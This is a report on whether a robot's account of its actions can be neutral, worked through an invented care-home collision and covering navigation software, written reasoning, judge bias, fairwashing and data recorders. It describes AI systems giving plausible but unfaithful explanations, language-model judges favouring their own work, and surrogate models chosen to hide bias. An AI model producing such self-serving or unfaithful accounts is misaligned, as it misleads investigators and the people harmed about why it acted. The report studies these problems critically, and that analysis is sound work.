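# Whether a robot's own account of its actions can be neutral, and how to check its reasoning

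## What a robot's account consists of and what neutrality would require

A robot's account of its actions is anything the robot or its software offers as a record of what it did or a reason for doing it. It may be a file of sensor readings, an explanation that software derives from the robot's program, or a sentence that a language model writes when someone asks. An engineer may want an account to find a fault, and an accident investigator may want one to establish causes. Someone who works beside the robot may only want to know what it will do next.

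An invented accident will serve as the running example. A robot in a care home is carrying a tray down a corridor. A laundry trolley blocks the right-hand side. The robot could pass the trolley on the left, or turn right into a day room and take a longer way round. It goes left and knocks a resident's walking frame, which stood against the left wall. Four accounts of this are all true:

- The scanner detected an obstacle on the right.
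- The left path was quicker.
- The software did not recognise the walking frame as an obstacle.
- The maker had set a small clearance, the distance that the robot tries to keep from things around it.

The first account draws attention to the trolley and whoever left it there, while the last draws attention to the maker. True accounts can compete because a listener usually wants to hear only one or two causes, and any selection leaves others out.

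### From sensor readings to movement

A robot's policy is the part that turns observations and instructions into actions. Some engineers write the policy as readable rules, which makes it a decision program. A common form is the behaviour tree. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) defines it as a tree whose leaves either check a condition or carry out an action, and whose nodes run only when a signal called a tick reaches them from the root. The inner nodes route the ticks. A Sequence node tries its children from left to right and stops at the first that fails or is still running, while a Fallback node stops at the first that succeeds or is still running. Two or three such nodes can express "if the way ahead is clear, drive on; otherwise find another path". Another form, the belief-desire-intention agent, keeps explicit lists of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has adopted.

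*The Marathon 2* (2020) presents Navigation2, an open-source package for mobile robots. A top-level behaviour tree directs the robot's movement by calling a planner, which searches for a path, and a controller, which steers the robot along it. When these fail, the tree calls recovery steps that clear the robot's map, spin the robot in place to look again, and then wait for moving obstacles to leave.

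The planner works on a cost map, a grid in which each cell has a cost for driving there. Walls come from a stored floor plan. *Improving the ROS 2 Navigation Stack with Real-Time Local Costmap Updates* (2024) explains that other obstacles come from the laser scanner by default. An object that the scanner misses therefore adds no cost, so a walking frame with thin legs could stand in plain view and still be absent from the robot's map. Another layer "inflates" each known obstacle by raising the cost of the cells around it, and according to *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (2023), this added cost decays exponentially with distance.

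People choose the numbers that determine a robot's clearance from obstacles. *Natural-Language to Nav2* (2026) uses a robot radius of 0.65 metres, an inflation radius of 1.3 metres and a scaling factor of 3.0 in its simulated tests, so the added cost halves about every 23 centimetres farther from an obstacle. The *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide* (2017) recommends entering an outline slightly larger than the robot's real one, for safety. The statement "The maker had set a small clearance" refers to settings like these, which an investigator could read in a configuration file.

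Other policies come from training. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. Google announced the first, RT-2, in July 2023, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Its developers trained a language model that could also process images to output robot actions directly. The robot could then carry a can of cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she had never appeared in the robot data. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) divides the usual design into three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a language-model backbone combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the control signals. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* counts this design among the most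 common ways of controlling robots. In November 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a new vision-language-action model, which Parada (2026) presents in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable so far.

If a network like this had controlled the care robot, the fourth account would not correspond to any distance set in the software. The robot might pass close to walls because the demonstrations in its training data did.

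Some of these models also generate text before they move, which researchers call chain of thought and this report calls written reasoning. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes one such model, which can run with "thinking" on or off. With thinking on, the model generates a short passage about the instruction and the scene, adds it to its input, and then outputs an action. The passages are mundane, along the lines of "move the gripper to the left". The paper reports better progress on multi-step tasks with thinking on. It also claims that the text lets people inspect the robot's plans and predict its next steps, and describes the evidence for that benefit as qualitative. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) acknowledges that generating the text takes time and lets its model skip it selectively, so a robot may have written reasons for only some of its movements.

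### Where an account comes from

The simplest kind of account is a log in which the robot saves its readings, internal states and actions as it runs. For the collision, the log might hold an obstacle 1.1 metres away on the right, a chosen path and a wheel speed, each with a timestamp. A data recorder is a device or module that keeps such material for later investigation.

Software can also compute an explanation from a decision program by retracing which conditions held and which costs the planner compared, then putting the result into a sentence. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues note in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* that such an explanation can use the same symbols as the planner and compare the costs of different plans directly. "The left path was quicker" can then be based on the same figures the planner used to choose the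 path. The survey also notes that an explainer may mention only a few of the preconditions and goals to avoid overloading the listener, which makes the explanation reflect the decision less fully.

The third kind is written reasoning, which is available only from a learned policy that generates text before it acts. The fourth is an answer that software generates after the action, usually in reply to a question. For example, when a nurse asks why the robot hit the frame, a language model composes a reply, which may draw on the log or only on the camera images.

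A listener cannot tell from the wording which kind of account they are hearing. "There was an obstacle on the right" could be a log entry, the result of a trace through the program, a line the network generated before the robot turned, or a guess a language model made afterwards.

For learned models, a good deal depends on the order of generation. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, working at the carmaker Li Auto, compare two orders, which they call think-then-act and decide-then-explain. Let v stand for the images, i for the instruction, r for the reasoning text and d for the decision. A think-then-act model factors the probability of its output as

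p(r, d | v, i) = p(r | v, i) × p(d | r, v, i)

The decision is computed from r among other things, so a mistake in the text can turn into a mistake in the movement. A decide-then-explain model reverses the order:

p(d, r | v, i) = p(d | v, i) × p(r | d, v, i)

If a robot chooses an action before writing its account, the account may describe the decision correctly but cannot have contributed to it while the robot was running. Writing the account first makes it possible for the text to influence the decision, but does not ensure that it does. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) warns that written reasoning can be "decorative", and argues that training a model on examples of good reasoning cannot by itself guarantee that the text affects the choice of action.

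### Five properties that come apart

An account is accurate if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything that affected the action. It is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action, and plausible if it convinces a listener.

The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations follows Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language software. They give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to explain another model's decisions. Its explanations can be plausible without being faithful, because its training rewards it for resembling what people write and nothing ties its output to the other model's workings. They also consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They suggest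 that this may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an explanation is plausible if it convinces, whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

Asking people how good an explanation seems therefore cannot measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people work better with explanations than without them does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, though every highlight misrepresented how it had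 decided. They are equally sceptical of designs that developers call inherently interpretable, a label that could cover both behaviour trees and written reasoning, and want them to face the same tests as everything else. They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached its conclusion in a different way.

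It is especially easy for a robot's explanation to sound plausible, because people readily see minds in robots. Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* describes an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a person trying to trick a humanoid robot by moving a ball from one cup to another while the robot looked away. Of the viewers, 19% attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it, although robots arguably have no working model of other minds. Thellman and de Graaf recommend that robots explain themselves in terms of beliefs and desires, since listeners find that language natural. In a belief-desire-intention agent, "it believed that the left was clear" can refer to an entry in a list of beliefs, but the same sentence from a neural network may sound just as good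 without corresponding to anything that anybody has identified.

The fifth property is neutrality. An account is neutral if its choice of facts and wording does not depend on whom it helps or harms. This adapts the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002). Gert calls somebody impartial toward a group in a certain respect if their conduct in that respect does not depend on which members gain or lose. Whether a robot is neutral therefore can't be answered until somebody names the group and the respect. In the corridor, the group might be the resident, the staff and the maker, and the respect is the selection and wording of facts. An account could be neutral between the resident and the staff and still favour the maker over both.

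Gert had in mind agents that make choices, and a logging module has no stake in who gets the blame. Any interests would come from the people who decided which events to store, wrote the answer templates or picked the training examples. Neutrality therefore requires something of the maker as well as the software. It is also a weak requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parent who has promised an heirloom to one of two sons, then tosses a coin to decide who gets it. The toss is impartial, but most people would call it wrong. Software that picked one of the four corridor accounts at random would likewise be neutral, but of little use to an investigator.

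Versions of the corridor accident show how an account can have one property and lack another.

| Account | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "An obstacle stood on the right", when a reflection had fooled the scanner | faithful | accurate |
| "A trolley stood on the right", from a program that always passes on the left | accurate | faithful |
| "The left path was quicker" | faithful | complete |
| A printout of every reading, map cell and cost, handed to a nurse | complete | plausible |
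| "I moved over to give the resident room", when the resident played no part in the decision | plausible | faithful |
| A log in which a clock fault has scrambled the times at random | neutral | accurate |
| "A trolley stood on the right", under a rule that keeps the maker's settings out of every answer | accurate | neutral |

In the last row, only the rule behind the sentence is biased, so nobody could discover the bias from the answer alone.

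### Interventions and counterfactuals

To judge whether an account is faithful, we have to find out what the action depended on. The basic tool is the intervention, which means setting one variable to a chosen value, holding all else fixed, and seeing what changes. Suppose engineers can replay the corridor in a simulator that reproduces the original run. They remove the trolley, and the robot drives straight on without touching the frame. They put the trolley back and shorten the route through the day room until it is the quicker one, and the robot turns right. They then restore the original route and mark the frame's cells on the map as occupied. The left gap is now too narrow, so the planner again chooses the day room. Finally, they undo that change and raise the clearance, which increases the penalty on the left gap enough that the planner still chooses the day room.

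Each replay supports a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if some fact had been different, such as "If the maker had set a larger clearance, the robot would have missed the frame." All four interventions prevent the collision, so they confirm all four accounts and give no reason to prefer one over another.

Engineers can expose a false account by changing the scene and watching what the robot does. Suppose a robot turns left in a corridor with a resident and a trolley in it, and says it moved over to give the resident room. The engineers remove the resident, and the robot still goes left. This isn't conclusive, because the trolley might have been a second, sufficient reason to turn. So they put the resident back and remove the trolley, and the robot drives straight on. In this corridor, the resident's presence was neither needed for the turn nor enough to cause it.

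Which intervention is relevant depends on the question. People who ask why something happened often mean to ask why something else did not, as Thellman and de Graaf observe, and they rarely state that alternative, which is called the contrast. The travel times explain why the robot went left rather than right, while the frame missing from the map explains why it went left rather than stopping.

Engineers can edit a learned model's written reasoning even when the model has no clearance setting to edit. Lin and colleagues replaced the text that a think-then-act model had generated with an incorrect version, and kept the images and the model the same. The model's F1 score on navigation decisions, a measure of correctness that runs up to 100%, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. The text clearly had a strong influence on that model's decisions, though Lin and colleagues note that it need not have been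 their only source.

### Impartial accounts and sound reasoning

Whether a robot's account is impartial and whether the reasoning behind its action was sound are separate questions that need different evidence. To check impartiality, investigators have to compare what the software reported with what it could have reported, and ask whether the selection would have been different had the blame fallen on someone else. To check soundness, they trace the path from observations to action and ask whether the robot used the inputs that mattered, applied the rules its designers specified, and arrived at an action those rules support. Engineers can check a decision program by searching all its possible runs for one that breaks a stated property, a method known as model checking, but with a learned model they depend much more on experiments.

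A robot can report bad reasoning faithfully. Suppose the care robot's program counts travel time and ignores anything that a resident might lean on. The robot would be giving a faithful answer if it said, "The left path was four seconds quicker, and the program gives no weight to walking frames." That answer is quite possibly neutral too, since it does not hide the maker's part in the decision, although the reasoning it describes is poor. Wachowiak and colleagues remark that when an explanation reveals a correct decision made for the wrong reasons, the user ought to trust the robot less. A robot can also reason well and report it unfaithfully. It might weigh everything properly and stop well short of the frame, while its log records "resident obstructed robot" because the maker wrote the log's template with liability in mind.

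## Why a true account can still be partial

The four accounts of the care-home collision were all true, but they directed attention to different people. Whoever designs the account has to choose which question to answer, which causes to mention, how abstractly to describe them and what to leave out, and those choices determine which account a listener hears.

### Four choices behind a true answer

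Someone who asks "Why did the robot go left?" may have expected any one of at least five alternatives, and each needs a different answer.

| What the listener expected | A true answer | Whose part comes into view |
|---|---|---|
| The robot would drive straight on | A trolley blocked the right-hand side | Whoever left the trolley |
| It would pass on the left without touching anything | A walking frame stood against the wall | The resident |
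| It would go through the day room | The left path was quicker | The maker, who gave travel time its weight |
| It would stop | The software did not recognise the frame as an obstacle | The maker |
| It would avoid so narrow a gap | The maker had set a small clearance | The maker |

Unless the listener names the contrast, the software has to guess it or apply a default. A nurse who has just picked up the frame probably wants to know why the robot did not stop. If the software instead explains why the robot did not drive straight on, it will report that a trolley blocked the right-hand side. That answer is true, but it does not explain why the robot did not stop, and it sends her looking for whoever left the trolley.

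Even with the contrast fixed, there are usually several causes to choose from. In *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* (2023), Stange and Kopp draw on Tim Miller's 2019 review of how people explain things to one another. An explainer selects the reasons most useful to the listener rather than giving them all. Miller also reports that people tend to pick causes that depart from what is normal. In the corridor, the trolley is unusual, while the clearance setting is the same every day. Software that copied this habit would keep naming trolleys, wet floors and misplaced chairs as the causes of accidents, and would hardly ever name a setting. This would benefit the maker, even though nobody had designed the software to protect the maker.

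Papagni and Koeszegi (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, point out that designers have no generally accepted principle for choosing which causes to include in an explanation. Some of the research they cite favours simple explanations, and some treats complexity as a sign of quality.

A true account can also be partial because of how specific its descriptions are. "A trolley that the night shift left out", "a trolley" and "an obstacle" can all refer to the same object, but only the first mentions the night shift. Likewise, "the maker set a clearance of 20 centimetres" identifies a decision and who made it, while "the robot passed close to the wall" leaves out both. A maker could truthfully describe other people's contributions concretely and its own abstractly, as in "The night shift left a trolley in the corridor, and a configuration value was unsuitable."

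Finally, listeners tend to assume that an answer includes whatever mattered most, so an omission can mislead them even if every statement is true. A fact may be omitted because a rule excluded it or because the robot never detected it. If the frame was missing from the robot's map, software that composes its answers from that map cannot mention it. An investigator would need another source, such as a corridor camera or the resident, to notice the omission.

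### Can any account be neutral?

One view is that no account can be neutral, because every explanation serves some interest. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen supplied a well-known theory that points this way. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, as Halilovic and Krivic note in *Robot Explanation Identity* (2024). His theory specifies a why-question by three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

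P is the topic, here the fact that the robot went left. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P, such as going left, taking the day-room route and stopping. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact counts as an answer. An explanation has the form "P, rather than the rest of X, because A", where A is true and relevant according to R.

The nurse, an engineer and a lawyer might agree on P and X but differ over R. The nurse may want an explanation that cites something the staff can change, the engineer something in the program, and the lawyer a choice that somebody could have made differently. For van Fraassen, the context of the question supplies both X and R, so the physical facts of the collision do not determine which explanation is right.

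This is a good argument that explanations are relative to questions, but it doesn't show that they all favour somebody, because "interest" has two meanings. The nurse wants to know why the robot did not stop, which is one kind of interest. She may also gain if the blame falls elsewhere, which is another. An account can be relative to the first kind without depending on the second. The software's answer to her question is neutral between the staff and the maker if it would give the same causes whichever of them those causes embarrassed.

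According to the pragmatic theory, a stake can enter unnoticed wherever someone other than the questioner fills in X and R. That may happen often. Stange and Kopp report that participants in a study of an interactive robot hesitated to ask for explanations even when the researchers had specifically told them to. If robots volunteer explanations because people don't ask, the designers choose both the question and the answer.

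Papagni and Koeszegi accept that explanations depend on the people involved and their interests, and propose that the parties negotiate. They consider an explanation successful when everyone concerned finds it plausible in the context. They say its purpose is to give the best understanding of the causes, rather than the most accurate account possible. This suits one of their examples, a library robot that recommends a book. The corridor case is harder because the robot holds nearly all the information, an imbalance they describe themselves, and the resident may not be in the conversation. They also expect a plausible explanation to fit the parties' prior beliefs. A nurse who already thinks that her colleagues leave trolleys everywhere will readily agree that the trolley was to blame. Her agreement is some evidence that she understood the explanation, but little evidence that it was fair to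 her colleagues.

### The record that nobody worded

The log's strongest advantage is that the engineers decided what to record before the accident. They could not know which resident or nurse it would involve, so they could not have shaped the record to favour either one. This is a better reason to consider the log neutral than the one sometimes given, that nobody chose its words.

They did know that their own company would be involved in every accident. A maker can therefore bias a record in its own favour before any accident happens. It might store every detected obstacle but not the clearance setting in use at the time, or keep the robot's final path but discard the alternatives the planner rejected. In the corridor case, such a log would show an obstacle on the right and a path to the left, but give no sign that a different setting would have sent the robot through the day room.

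Somebody also chose the log's categories. "Obstacle" covers both a trolley and a person, and if there is no obstacle entry for the left side, a hurried reader could conclude that nothing was there, when the log shows only that the software detected nothing. A list of readings also doesn't explain by itself why the robot acted as it did. Somebody has to select from the readings to explain that, which involves all the choices described above, and a company can publish a few true lines and withhold the rest. A log is better understood as material for checking such a selection than as a neutral account.

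### Neutrality as a procedure

On a third view, neutrality is a property of the rule that produces accounts, rather than of any single sentence. The rule might require the software to address every relevant contrast and to give the same answers to everyone who asks. After the collision, the software would tell the nurse, the resident's family and the maker's lawyer why the robot did not drive straight on, take the day-room route or stop, and why it accepted so narrow a gap.

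The second half of that rule conflicts with a good deal of advice on robot explanations. Halilovic and Krivic argue that robots should tailor explanations to the listener's background. Tailoring the vocabulary seems harmless, since an engineer who hears "inflation radius" and a resident who hears "the distance it tries to keep" would both learn that the setting mattered. Tailoring the choice of causes is riskier, so a fair procedure would give every listener the same causes. The maker's contributions to an accident are mostly technical, while those of staff and residents are mostly easy for anyone to picture. A robot that drops technical causes for non-technical listeners will tend to leave out the maker's part when it talks to the people it has harmed.

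An account can still be biased when every listener gets the same one, as happens when software never mentions its maker's settings. Engineers could test for this bias by swapping the parties and keeping the physical events the same. Suppose they simulate the collision twice with an identical clearance, but the configuration file records that the maker chose the value in one run and that the care home chose it in the other. They then ask the same question after each run. The answers may properly name different parties, but the clearance should appear in both or in neither, with similar prominence. If it appears only when the care home chose it, the choice of facts depends on whom they harm, so the account is not neutral.

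A maker could still pass by leaving clearance out of every answer, regardless of who set it, so the procedure also has to cover the relevant contrasts. For example, "why did it accept so narrow a gap?" is hard to answer without mentioning the clearance.

It is hard to decide which contrasts are relevant. A report limited to the alternatives that the planner compared would omit options the designers never gave it, such as waiting for someone to move the trolley, and a missing option may be the real fault. Including every conceivable alternative would make the report endless. The parties, including residents or their representatives, could instead agree on a list before the robot enters service. Somebody would still have to judge what belongs on the list, but they would do so openly and before an accident gave anyone a motive to slant it.

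The procedural view seems the most useful of the three, because it treats explanations as relative to questions and still gives an investigator something to test. It also makes neutrality a matter of degree, since a procedure can cover more or fewer of the relevant contrasts.

### Explanations that people like

Interests can shape a robot's account even when no one intends to deceive. Makers have to write templates for a robot's answers, and it is natural to keep the ones that users respond to well. Several experiments suggest that choosing templates this way could favor explanations for qualities other than accuracy.

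*Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* (Stange and Kopp, 2020) tested online whether a social robot's explanations changed how people saw its surprising or undesirable behaviour. The 97 participants watched six videos of robot behaviour, each paired with a spoken explanation. The explanations significantly increased how understandable people found every behaviour except the one they already understood best. They also raised the desirability ratings of three of the four behaviours people had found undesirable, but had no significant effect on the ratings of the desirable ones. Explanations that only stated the action and those that only gave a reason for it had similar effects, and explanations that did both had a larger effect.

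So an explanation can make unwelcome behaviour more acceptable. This may be appropriate, since a good reason should sometimes change our opinion of an action. But the study compared types of explanation, not true explanations with false ones, so it does not show whether participants would have been as forgiving if the robot had given a reason that played no part in its behaviour.

In *Self-Explaining Social Robots*, Stange, Hassan and colleagues (2022), from the same group, cite the finding that people rate undesirable behaviour more positively after an explanation, and build on it by giving a robot the ability to explain itself. They use explanation types that users had rated well in the earlier tests. The software fills these in by tracing the robot's internal decision process, which includes needs such as social contact and battery charge, so the content is connected to what the robot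 did, but user ratings influenced the form. Other makers could use the same persuasive forms without the tracing, and their users might not notice the difference.

In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) had two simulated robots play a competitive board game. One explained its moves, and the other only announced them. The explanations did not change how people rated the robot's competence, intelligence, likeability or safety, but people saw the explaining robot as livelier and more human-like. This is evidence that explanations don't always improve people's opinion of a robot. It doesn't show whether the participants could have recognised an inaccurate explanation. A robot that seems livelier might also make listeners more inclined to accept talk of beliefs and intentions.

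Edmonds and colleagues compared trust with performance more directly in *A Tale of Two Explanations* (2019). Their robot learned from human demonstrations to open medicine bottles, using one model of what its sense of touch should register and another of the order of steps. The researchers showed people different kinds of explanation drawn from these models. Detailed, real-time displays of the robot's internal decisions built more trust than a text summary did. But the explanations that built the most trust did not necessarily correspond to the parts of the system that contributed most to opening the bottles. A maker who chose explanations by the trust they produced could therefore emphasise parts that contributed less to the task. The experiment measured trust and task success, so it does not show that either the displays or the text summaries were inaccurate.

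When a language model writes the answer, training can have a similar effect to choosing templates by user ratings, because developers commonly train these models on people's judgements of which answers are better. Somebody comparing two answers about the corridor usually can't see the planner's costs, so they can reward an answer for being clear, polite and believable, but not for reflecting the decision. An apologetic answer about squeezing past a trolley may well score higher than a flat statement that the program gives no weight to walking frames.

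### Language models that judge their own work

Language models may also judge their own work leniently. This would matter if the maker used one model to produce a robot's decision or its explanation, then asked the same model whether the result was reasonable. Researchers call this self-preference and usually study it in "judges", language models that score the output of other models. Recent measurements of its size differ.

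The simplest test for bias compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives other answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explains that this is unreliable because a strong model's answers may deserve the higher score. It proposes subtracting an independent "gold" judgement of each answer from the judge's score, so that only the excess counts as bias.

Uncertainty can also look like self-preference, because a judge that is unsure about a hard question may pick its own wrong answer more or less at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reproduced four influential studies and used a control group of matched outputs to estimate how much apparent self-preference arises this way. Uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of it on average, and half of the reported results lost statistical significance. Some evidence of bias remained,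 but much less than the original studies suggested.

It helps to use criteria that a computer can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models act as both authors and judges. In one task the models wrote code for 177 problems, and the judges had to decide whether the code would pass each of 5,685 tests. Running the tests gave the right answer. For a judge J and an author G, let O(J, G) be the share of tests that G's code failed but J wrongly marked as passed. The measure of self-preference is then

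ratio = O(J, J) ÷ (average of O(J, G) over authors from unrelated model families)

A ratio of 1 means the judge is no more lenient towards its own code than towards unrelated models' code. Eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1, and the other four showed no significant bias in their own favour. GPT-5's ratio was about 20 (95% interval roughly 17 to 25), but it judged 97% of all tests correctly, so the ratio describes a small share of its verdicts. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the cases by difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in three groups and fell to zero in the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains some of the effect but probably not all of it.

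On a second task, which asked models to follow simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two judges had ratios significantly above 1. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias on this task but did not remove it. A third task covered medical conversations, where many criteria were matters of opinion and the reference was a majority vote among five judges. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, while the Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family. Self-preference was greater on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy, which is a bad sign for robot accounts because they depend so much on wording.

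*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also includes medical questions. Each of its eight judges ranked its own answer more favourably than the rest of the panel did. The size of the effect did not follow the quality of the answers, and it depended on the measure. One judge, Opus, inflated its own scores by only 0.02 but placed its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers. The other judges also ranked Opus first, so that high placement is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem.

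*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated a model's style from its authorship. The researchers gave ten models the same 200 one-sentence story ingredients, and each model chose sets of 20. No model wrote any prose, so a judge could not recognise its own phrasing. The models then scored the sets on a 7-point scale without knowing who had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. After the researchers adjusted for set quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average difference was effectively zero (0.003 points).

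They then paired sets that a judge had scored almost equally, and presented each one both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, while who had actually made the selection had no significant effect. All ten judges scored sets higher under the "own" label. In a smaller test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

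Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, also found that models judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own previous turn. In their tests, though, telling a model that the action was its own had little effect by itself. The two papers' findings on plain labels differ, perhaps because the tasks were so different, but in both, changing how identical material was presented changed its score.

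All of these experiments measured scores for finished work, and none involved a robot, so they do not show whether a language model would leave its own mistakes out of an explanation. They do give a maker reason not to let a model grade its own account, and to hide the author's identity from whichever model grades it. Chae and colleagues' design closely resembles the swap described for the corridor, since it keeps the material fixed and changes only whose work it appears to be.

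### Choosing an honest-looking model

Some partial accounts are meant to deceive. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* how a company could defend a biased system by choosing a simple model that imitates it and looks fair. They use "fairwashing" to mean creating the false impression that a machine-learning model respects some ethical value.

The method exploits a common way of explaining an opaque model. An analyst records the model's decisions and fits a readable substitute to them, such as a rule list, which is a series of if-then rules that a program tries in order until one applies. Many different rule lists may imitate the original about equally well. The software that Aïvodji and colleagues wrote, LaundryML, searches for lists that minimise

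(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × length

Error is the share of cases in which the list's decision differs from the original model's. Unfairness is the difference in the list's rate of favourable decisions between two groups, such as men and women. Raising β gives apparent fairness more weight in the search, and λ penalises long lists. The software produces many candidates, and a dishonest company picks the most convenient one.

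One experiment used US census records and an opaque model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For the group of people to whom the company had to answer, the model's unfairness was 0.13, a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The researchers generated 50 rule lists at each of twelve settings, kept those with at most half the original unfairness, and chose as a substitute the one that agreed with the model most often. It matched 90.8% of the model's decisions and had an unfairness of 0.058. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important factor in the original model and the least important in the substitute. On criminal-justice records, unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the substitute matched only 74.8% of the decisions.

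Satisfying individuals was even easier. The company could fit a separate rule list to each complainant and the people most similar to her. At the highest setting of β, the software found a list for every rejected woman it considered in the census data. Each list gave the woman the same rejection and had no measured unfairness among the people similar to her. Each woman would receive an explanation that matched her own result without seeing the pattern across all the cases.

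Aïvodji and colleagues worked with tables of personal data, so their figures are not estimates for robots, but the method would carry over quite easily. Suppose the care robot has a learned policy that tends to leave less room for residents with walking frames. The maker fits hundreds of rule lists to a month of the robot's movements. Some mention walking frames. Others predict nearly as many movements from corridor width and time of day, because residents with frames mostly use a narrow corridor in the mornings. The maker publishes a list that doesn't mention walking frames. Its rules correctly predict most of what the robot does, but they may not reflect how the policy makes its decisions.

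An investigator could ask to see the rejected rule lists, or test the published one on movements that the maker did not use to choose it. In preliminary tests, Aïvodji and colleagues found that their substitute models agreed slightly less well with the original model on people outside the group used to fit them. A slight drop would be hard to tell from ordinary error, so experimenting on the robot itself would be better. The engineers could send it down the same corridor at the same hour, with and without a walking frame beside the resident, and measure how much room it leaves.

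## What a data recorder can and cannot establish

Investigators can replay an accident, or test a maker's explanation of it, only if they have a record of what the robot sensed and did at the time. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public would be unlikely to trust robots without it. In *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield (2019) wanted the law to require such recorders, because the victim of a robot accident otherwise depends on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what happened.

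*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claimed that a recorder which stored the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot had decided wrongly. That depends on what the recorder stores, and on whether the robot has any internal states that express reasons.

### The draft standard

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contains a first draft of an open standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot's controller to the recorder, so recording cannot affect what the robot does. The draft specifies the data and their format but not the hardware.

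The recorder keeps three kinds of record. One metadata record identifies the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder and a responsible person. One other record gives the number of stored entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are robot data records, which describe the robot's operation. Every record carries the date and the recorder's time in milliseconds, and ends with a checksum, a short code computed from the contents that helps reveal corrupted data. Robot data records also include the time on the robot's own clock, in case the two clocks differ.

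The draft has fields for the commanded and actual positions of motors, battery level, several kinds of sensor, sound clips, camera stills, users' commands, the robot's replies and Wi-Fi status. A field called decC holds a four-digit code for the robot's decision, followed by a reason in words if the robot supplies one. By default, the recorder stores motor and short-range sensor values every two seconds, a camera image every ten seconds, and commands as they arrive.

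One sample entry in the draft comes from a small wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. Two sensors read higher than the rest, and the decision field contains "0020:obstacle detected". According to a comment printed beside the entry, the robot was turning left to avoid an obstacle on the right, but the comment is not part of the stored data. Each manufacturer or operator chooses its own decision codes, so an outsider would need their list of codes to learn that 0020 means a left turn.

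### A log of the corridor accident

Suppose that the care robot follows the draft and travels at half a metre per second. The draft has no field for a laser scanner, so the maker puts the scanner's readings in sysX, a field that makers can define for themselves. The log might contain these entries, with the robot's clock and the checksums left out:

| Recorder time | Stored data | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
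| 14:32:05:000 | camF 01:00307200:[image] | A still from the front camera |
| 14:32:06:000 | actV 001:+0500.00, actV 002:+0500.00, sysX 01:R 3.10 | Both wheels at 500 mm per second; obstacle 3.1 m away on the right |
| 14:32:08:000 | actV 001:+0500.00, actV 002:+0500.00, sysX 01:R 2.10 | The same speed; obstacle 2.1 m away |
| 14:32:08:300 | decC 0020:obstacle detected | In this maker's list, 0020 means "pass on the left" |
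| 14:32:10:000 | actV 001:+0480.00, actV 002:+0520.00, sysX 01:R 1.10 | Right wheel faster, so the robot is bearing left |
| 14:32:12:000 | actV 001:+0500.00, actV 002:+0500.00, sysX 01:R 0.40 | Straight again, with the obstacle close by |
| 14:32:15:000 | camF 01:00307200:[image] | The next still |

The log is good evidence that the robot began to veer left after its software registered an obstacle on the right, but it contains no trace of the collision. If the robot hit the walking frame at 14:32:11, it did so between two sets of readings, and it travelled a metre in that interval. An accelerometer might have registered the impact, but at this sampling rate the recorder would probably have missed it.

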